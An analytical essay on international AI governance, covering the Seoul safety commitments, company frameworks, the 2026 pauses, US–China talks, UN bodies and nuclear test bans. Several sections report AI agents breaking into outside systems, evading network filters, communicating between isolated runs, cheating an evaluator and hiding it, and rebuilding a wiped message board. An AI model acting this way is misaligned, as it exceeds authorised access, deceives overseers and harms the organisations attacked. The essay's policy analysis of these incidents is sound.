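Summit commitments work only if companies keep their word, because a summit, unlike the European Commission, cannot fine a developer or restrict its model. The most demanding are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai. Four more signed later.

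### The promise not to build a dangerous model

Each company agreed that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it will handle severe risks. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explains which safeguards will keep the model below them. If no safeguards can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

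This promise covers training as well as release, which few existing rules do. But the company carries out nearly every step itself. For example, the company might set its threshold at "significant" help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, then find in its tests that 20% of novices succeed at a key step without the model and 30% with it. The company decides whether ten percentage points is significant, whether its filters reduce the danger enough, and whether to stop, and another company with the same results could release its model.

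Governments could have made some of these decisions instead of the companies. Under the Seoul text, companies should align their thresholds with any relevant international agreement their home governments have joined. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies still based their frameworks on their own thresholds.

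### Who published a framework, and why

Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, the month after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The count was still twelve that December. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to honour the commitment. Two of the eight had published something: IBM a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

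The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update, grading nine developers on safety using evidence gathered up to early June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed in Seoul, but two of those seven, Z.ai and the French company Mistral, still hadn't published a framework. All five American developers in the index had published one. Compliance is therefore better among the companies closest to the frontier than the figure of 12 out of 20 suggests.

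The summit cannot have caused all of these frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic developed it with METR. Several other companies also began publishing such policies before they had promised to.

The Seoul summit probably had more effect on companies that had no framework yet. The number of frameworks reached twelve around the deadline and then stayed there for at least nine months, which suggests that companies were responding to the deadline. If they had been responding mainly to customers or to the general mood, we would expect new frameworks to keep appearing through 2025. A selection effect is still likely, because companies that intended to write a framework had more reason to sign. Some companies may have written their frameworks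 only months earlier than they would have without the summit.

The wording also spread to companies that never signed. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made their own safety commitments in December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these closely resemble the Seoul text. The companies promised to assess models before release. This was probably easy to promise, since Chinese rules from 2023 already required security assessments before the release of many public AI services, according to Zhang and colleagues.

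Some governments have since made frameworks compulsory. California has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The summit may have helped lawmakers by making frameworks look normal, but Anthropic and METR had already provided the template.

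### Whether the promise to stop has held

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. The scoring involves judgement, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

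The wording on pauses matters more here than the scores. Most frameworks say the company "may consider" major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if every company lowers its standards a little, each can still claim to follow its own framework. An outsider could not predict from such a framework whether the company would pause development.

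In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

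Anthropic's reason is serious, but it was just as true in May 2024, when the company signed in Seoul. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public, so a company can follow the procedure while giving up much of the substance. Downs and colleagues would have expected this. Most of the leading companies published a framework, which is easy to do, but four of them backed away from the harder step of stopping while rivals continue. They did so before any leading company was publicly known to have cancelled a model under its framework.

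The frameworks have had some effect on how companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it launched the model with stronger protection against theft and misuse. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. In both cases the company added safeguards and released the model, which the Seoul text allows. Building the safeguards may have delayed the releases, but the companies have not said by how much.

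### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 countries relied on disclosure. Their Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire that lets companies report how they follow the code. The questionnaire covers topics such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

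The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) reviewed them for the OECD. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed reports, but the Future of Life Institute found none from Meta, xAI or Mistral, nor from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which are based outside the G7.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, criticise the scheme as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their research suggests which risks companies leave out when they can choose what to report. Of the large listed companies they studied that develop general-purpose AI, 85% publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend. The sample omits several leading developers because they are not listed.

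Disclosure can change behaviour when it is compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. But investors would find it much harder to compare two companies' descriptions of how they manage risk than to compare tonnes of carbon dioxide from one year to the next.

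On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, a shorter questionnaire aimed especially at small and medium-sized companies. This should bring in more reports, but small companies do not train frontier models. Reports filed by 1 September will feed into the next review.

No Hiroshima report is publicly known to have changed a release. Such a change is unlikely because the questionnaire covers a company's general practices and the company can file it at any time, so no model has to wait for it. A report could still influence a later decision if a regulator or customer noticed something alarming in it, but companies can choose what to include.

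### What stopped in 2026

Companies halted important work in 2026 after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models and later a fourth.

Both companies then paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity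 tests and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader, and by 25 September it had stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed this to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Both may have contributed. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

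The US government ordered the most abrupt stop. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a safeguarded relative of its powerful Mythos models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days under export-control rules, citing national security. Export controls are meant to limit foreign access, but Nolan writes in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that Anthropic had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

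In a smaller case from China, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but said it would wait two weeks before letting people download the model so it could do more safety tests, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the wait to the model's hacking ability.

| What stopped | Date in 2026 | Length | Trigger | Who decided |
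|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Temporary; Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September | National security concerns | US Commerce Department |
| Download of GLM-5.3 | August | Two weeks planned | Hacking ability | Z.ai |
| Some OpenAI reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the environments | Followed break-ins by its models | Anthropic |
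| Other training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | By 25 September | No end date when announced | An agent that evaded a network filter, or earlier probes of government sites | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | No new date when reported | Failures in internal tests | OpenAI |

In public accounts, no international body played a part in any of these decisions. A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly came closest. On 21 September it published a brief on the OpenAI incidents, warning that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. OpenAI announced its broader pause within days, so the brief might have added to the pressure. However, press accounts named other triggers, and the panel can only advise.

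Some of the stopped work restarted quickly. OpenAI resumed its largest reinforcement learning run after the August pause, and Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model by September. OpenAI set no end date for its September pause and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. How much the pauses delayed frontier AI also depends on what the companies did during them. A two-week pause in one kind of training may delay the next model by less than two weeks if researchers can use the time and chips for other work.

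The American order shows that a government can make a company withdraw a frontier model within days, using existing powers and without a treaty. It also shows how little such an order does to restrain developers in other countries. By Nolan's account, Z.ai made its GLM-5.2 model available to subscribers in Beijing the next morning, though the two events were not directly connected.

### The case that summits shaped the standards

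A defender of the summits could still give them some credit. The Seoul text calls for companies to look for severe risks, let outsiders test their models, share information and protect unreleased models from theft. A company that does these things is more likely to notice a dangerous model and to have staff who can argue for a pause. When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in 2026, they may have been applying standards that diplomats had helped spread.

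This is plausible for outside testing. METR helped write Anthropic's first framework and later investigated the Hugging Face attack. But METR is a private non-profit, and it began working with Anthropic before the summit. METR's work is better evidence that outside experts influence companies than that international institutions do.

The incidents also gave companies strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to the Seoul commitments. A developer whose agents break into another company's systems may face lawsuits, worried customers and questions from legislators. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the UN panel's account that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until after an audit in July. Neither the company's framework nor its summit pledge led it to stop in May.

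Comparing signatories with other companies would help, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai all signed in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and the Future of Life Institute gives both low grades for sharing information, so outsiders would struggle to learn whether they had postponed anything. Z.ai's case shows that a company can delay a release for safety reasons without a published framework.

The summits probably contributed to the habits and vocabulary that companies brought to these decisions. I think they had little effect on how long any particular pause lasted, because the incidents alone would have given a company with no summit pledge good reason to stop.

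### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

Some company leaders now say they want to go more slowly but cannot do it alone. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work.

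Evaluators with that kind of access could see a model while only the company's staff were using it, which regulators mostly cannot do. But the evaluators could not stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot halt a system.

Amodei also called for coordination within the industry and between countries, but he considered stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. In his view, the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defined what would start a pause,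 what would end it or who would judge.

Supporters of a treaty can take encouragement from this, because the companies name the lack of an international agreement as a reason they do not slow down. But it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that seems unlikely to be met. Companies also have a financial reason not to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A company with such commitments would find a long pause very expensive even if its rivals paused too.

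The American government responded with another voluntary commitment. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and no other government is a party to it.

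Companies' record on an earlier set of commitments, made to the White House in 2023, gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, since they had mostly not promised to publish proof.

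Nobody had set up a way to monitor those commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a pledge, which is the information needed to estimate how much delay a pledge caused. The new accord's auditors could collect this information if they see release plans from before and after a safety review, but it will help outsiders only if the auditors can publish their findings.

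## Talks between the United States and China, and at the United Nations

Anthropic and OpenAI made their support for a pause depend on American and Chinese companies stopping together. The two governments have talked about AI several times since 2024, but public accounts of those talks mention no joint pause. Officials have mostly discussed accidents, nuclear weapons and how to test models. Many more countries discuss AI at the United Nations, but they have even less power there over the companies that build it.

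### What each step required

President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated the danger of losing control of AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to American export controls. Neither government made any commitments at the meeting.

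That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House summary at the time covered only that decision, so an AI system could still help detect a missile launch or recommend a response. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human in the loop for these decisions, so the United States gave up nothing it was known to want. This looks like the selection effect that worries sceptics, although a shared statement might discourage a later government from changing the policy.

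Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that it showed little interest. This changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. The first AI dialogue under Trump took place that September during the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The negotiators left chip export controls off the agenda, so the subject that had dominated in Geneva could not derail this meeting.

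Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and that its next meeting will be held by November. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is almost the same but refers to artificial intelligence where the American version has "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither version defines an incident or says when the channel will open.

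On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the topics the governments have discussed, this one bears most directly on a company's decision to release a model. A Chinese developer that learned a better way to detect misbehavior in a model might find a flaw and postpone the release. But sharing a test does not oblige any company to run it or to wait for the result.

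Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech that day, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as first saying "any military decisions", then narrowing this to "major" military actions. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military uses. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the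 arrangement would work or be monitored.

| Date | Step | What the governments undertook | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Nothing beyond attending | Whether to meet again |
| November 2024 | Statement in Peru | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Which supporting uses of AI are acceptable |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | To meet again by November and set up a channel | What counts as an incident, and when the channel opens |
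| 10 November 2026 | Bessent's speech | Nothing binding; he expected an exchange of testing practices | Whether developers would use them |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | By Bessent's account, to involve humans in major military actions | What counts as "major" or as involvement |

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round. Their seniority gives the dialogue some weight, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

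### Why neither government wants to slow down

American officials mainly fear losing their lead. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that policymakers saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. Realists would expect a country that sees AI this way to refuse a joint slowdown while it leads.

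Bessent also said in May that he did not think there would be any discussions with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to other countries. An official who reasons this way has another motive for speed, because slowing down would weaken his position in the negotiations that might restrain both sides. A supporter of a treaty could reply that the United States should negotiate limits now, while it still leads, but the Trump administration has not done so.

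Past agreements add to American reluctance. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington came to regard its deals on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on hacking as bad for American companies. According to the newspaper, China tends to win concessions by saying that it is behind.

Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Amodei's September essay probably did little to reassure them, because it called for a slower pace but also for blocking chip sales to China and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing will weigh the competitive effects of a proposal like this as well as its safety benefits. When Reuters asked about the essay on 14 September, China's foreign ministry criticised "threat narratives" but took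 no position on pacing. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

It is less clear how much China wants to build the most advanced general models. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the same think tank as Mehta, told the Los Angeles Times that China cares more about using AI throughout its economy. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts this. He thinks China has fallen behind because its developers lack computing power, and says some of their leaders have admitted they may never catch up.

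If Kennedy is right, China would give up little by agreeing to a cap on the largest training runs, and Beijing might accept one fairly easily. If Remler is right, China would probably want more chips in return, or a cap high enough to let its companies catch up first. American officials would find either request hard to accept.

### Why they talk anyway

Mythos showed both governments that a private company could build a model capable of breaking into banks, hospitals and government databases. Neither would want to mistake a rogue agent's attack for a deliberate one by the other. Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

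Chinese officials also seem to take loss of control more seriously than they did in Geneva. Zhao points to a safety framework from a Chinese standards committee that lists as risks models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping test environments. The framework recommends safety checks during training, but it is only guidance. On 1 September 2026 China's internet regulator called for vigilance about models that get around test environments. The Geneva meeting may have helped introduce these ideas, but Mythos and that summer's incidents are more obvious causes of the change.

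Zhao considers reporting accidents, controlling stray agents and stopping criminals from misusing AI the most practical subjects for cooperation. Neither country has to give up a training run to work on them. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still sees the dialogue as a useful way to build confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected no breakthrough in November but said that a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones.

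The United States is more willing to cooperate when the aim is to protect its supply chains. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, on securing sensitive technology and the supply chains behind AI. This fits Mearsheimer's view that powerful states use institutions to stay ahead.

### What the incident channel needs

A government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports do not automatically reach the federal officials who would use the channel. Zhao explains that China's binding rules for generative AI mostly apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so they may not cover an agent that escapes during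 internal training.

The two governments also need a threshold for sending a message. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that they would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo sees a less serious event, an agent's unauthorised access to websites, as a likely trigger. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but produce more false alarms and reveal more about each side's weaknesses.

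If the rule covered only harm to the other country, the United States would not have had to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. China might have wanted to know anyway, since the same kind of agent could have attacked a Chinese company next. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between the United States and China.

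The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Even if OpenAI had told the US government that day, and the government had told Beijing at once, the message would have arrived nine days after the attack began. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have spent those nine days not knowing who was responsible for the hundreds of agents that attacked it. The channel would be more useful if the victim could also ask questions, and if the other government had the power to get quick answers from its companies.

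Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff who can understand those questions, perhaps at existing safety institutes. Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. She also distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government would have little reason to report an attack it had ordered, so the channel would work mainly for accidents.

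None of these measures would directly stop a training run. The domestic reporting rules might matter more than the messages to the other country, because a government that learned quickly of an escape could order its own developer to stop. But a duty to report serious incidents might not have helped in May 2026, when OpenAI's engineers did not yet know they were dealing with a serious incident.

### The United Nations

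In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research for governments without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and asked the Dialogue's chairs to summarise the discussion. Neither body can license a model, inspect a company or impose a penalty, and neither covers military AI.

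The panel's first short brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered the OpenAI incidents. According to a summary of the brief by Rosenbacke and colleagues, between May and July OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. No person directed the individual steps. The panel called the incidents an early warning of one way that people could lose control of AI. It also warned that today's safeguards may fail once models can understand and plan around them.

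The panel published its brief less than four weeks after OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on the attack. That is quick for an international scientific body, and it partly answers the objection that such bodies are too slow for AI. But the panel only assesses existing evidence and cannot demand a company's records, so it depends on what developers and their chosen investigators disclose.

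The Security Council has much stronger powers. It can impose sanctions and make decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws against helping terrorists to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle require states to make AI developers report incidents, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto such a requirement.

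Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Council in a briefing on 23 September 2026 that AI could be a risk to all humanity, according to the Associated Press. A briefing does not oblige the Council or the companies to do anything. The United States also opposes giving the UN more control over AI. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over it.

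### Autonomous weapons

The UN's AI bodies leave out military uses partly because governments already discuss them elsewhere. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The talks concern weapons that states deploy, so company executives have much less say over their deployment than over the release of a chatbot.

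The group that conducts the talks decides by consensus, which lets any member block an agreement. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 governments asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. Its draft would prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully and put conditions on others, such as limits on their targets or on where and how long they operate.

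Most countries want something stronger than principles. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution supporting further talks on autonomous weapons. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the General Assembly cannot bind its members, and Russia can block consensus in Geneva.

China has supported a ban, but on a narrow definition. Its position papers describe an unacceptable weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can switch off once it starts. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a treaty with this definition could attract every major power and change almost none of their plans, the pattern Downs and colleagues warned about.

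In 1995, members of the same convention prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely deployed them. The ban took effect in 1998. It was easier than a ban on autonomous weapons would be, because armies could give up blinding lasers and still use other lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon, especially where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

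A mandate to negotiate from the November 2026 conference would only begin the drafting of a new protocol, and a completed protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. Until then, governments can keep developing these weapons under the existing laws of war.

What Bessent described after Shenzhen may also require very little. An American directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. If one approval is enough, a commander could authorise an operation in the morning and let drones choose their targets for the rest of the day. Requiring approval for every strike might force both armies to redesign some weapons.

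### Whether any plans changed

No public evidence shows that these talks changed a training run or a model's release date. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. The talks also do not explain the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which followed incidents involving the companies' own models. The lack of evidence is less informative about weapons, because armies keep their plans secret and neither government has agreed to let outsiders check them.

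The United States has meanwhile imposed export controls that could delay Chinese AI training. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules apply to Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

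These controls restrict the resource Chinese developers say they lack most. But the United States imposed them unilaterally to hold back Chinese companies while its own continue, and it tightened them while the AI dialogue was under way. If a joint limit on training ever reached the agenda, China would probably want to discuss the controls first.

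## Nuclear testing and missile defence

The United States and China have not limited their own frontier AI training, but the United States and the Soviet Union, while rivals, restricted nuclear tests from 1963 and missile defences from 1972. Both limits lasted for decades, and the surviving records indicate some of what the two governments would probably have done without them.

### The test pause of 1958–61

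In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They had no treaty and no inspectors, so each could start again at any time. No country tested in 1959, and the only tests in 1960 were three by France, which had not joined the pause.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out 59 tests that year, and the United States carried out 96 in 1962. The counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

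| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |

The average for 1958 to 1962, including the pause, was:

(116 + 0 + 3 + 71 + 178) ÷ 5 ≈ 74 tests a year

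Before 1958, the highest yearly total was 55 nuclear tests. Governments probably brought some tests forward to 1958 and postponed others until 1961 and 1962. The pause in testing therefore delayed many tests by two or three years, but it may not have prevented many.

### The move underground

In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. The treaty allows underground tests, because small ones are hard to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would need.

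The signatories moved their tests underground but did not test less. The United States carried out 151 tests from 1954 to 1958 and 229 from 1964 to 1968. The Soviet Union carried out 75 in each period.

A fully contained underground explosion releases very little fallout, according to the United Nations, although the Arms Control Association notes that many underground tests leaked. The treaty therefore did more to protect people from fallout than to slow weapons development.

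Public alarm about fallout might have pushed testing underground even without the treaty. France and China did not sign it, and both tested in the atmosphere after it. China, which first tested a weapon in October 1964, carried out all 23 of its atmospheric tests after the treaty. The contrast with the treaty's members suggests that it had some effect on them, but France and China may have stayed out because they wanted to test in the atmosphere.

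### How the explosions stopped

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and declared a moratorium the next year. The US House of Representatives had already voted 214 to 186 in 1988 to ban all but the smallest underground tests, with a condition on Soviet conduct, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

In 1992 Congress added a nine-month halt in nuclear testing to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed it although he opposed the halt. The law allowed a few more tests before 1996, but President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of them. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. All 24 of Britain's underground tests had been joint tests with the United States, so the American halt in practice also stopped British testing.

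Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions, began in 1994. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, after all five established nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped before the negotiations began, so the treaty cannot explain why they did.

The test ban treaty may explain more about why France and China stopped testing. France carried out no tests from 1992 to 1994, then six in 1995 and early 1996. China tested until July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. Both seem to have hurried to finish, and they would have had little reason to hurry if they had expected to ignore the treaty.

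Since September 1996 there have been only ten declared tests: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. None of these countries has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force because it still needs ratification by nine states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, have also stopped testing, at least for now. The treaty may have made testing more embarrassing even for them, or they may have feared sanctions or learned what they needed from a few tests.

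After more than a thousand tests, the value of another was doubtful for the United States. Experts interviewed by Losey thought that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (*Experts*, 2025). A worldwide halt therefore protects an American advantage, as realists would expect. Realists would find it harder to explain why China signed the test ban after only 45 tests.

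### Nuclear testing in 2026

This restraint is now less secure. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy conducts nuclear tests, and that some people thought Trump meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions.

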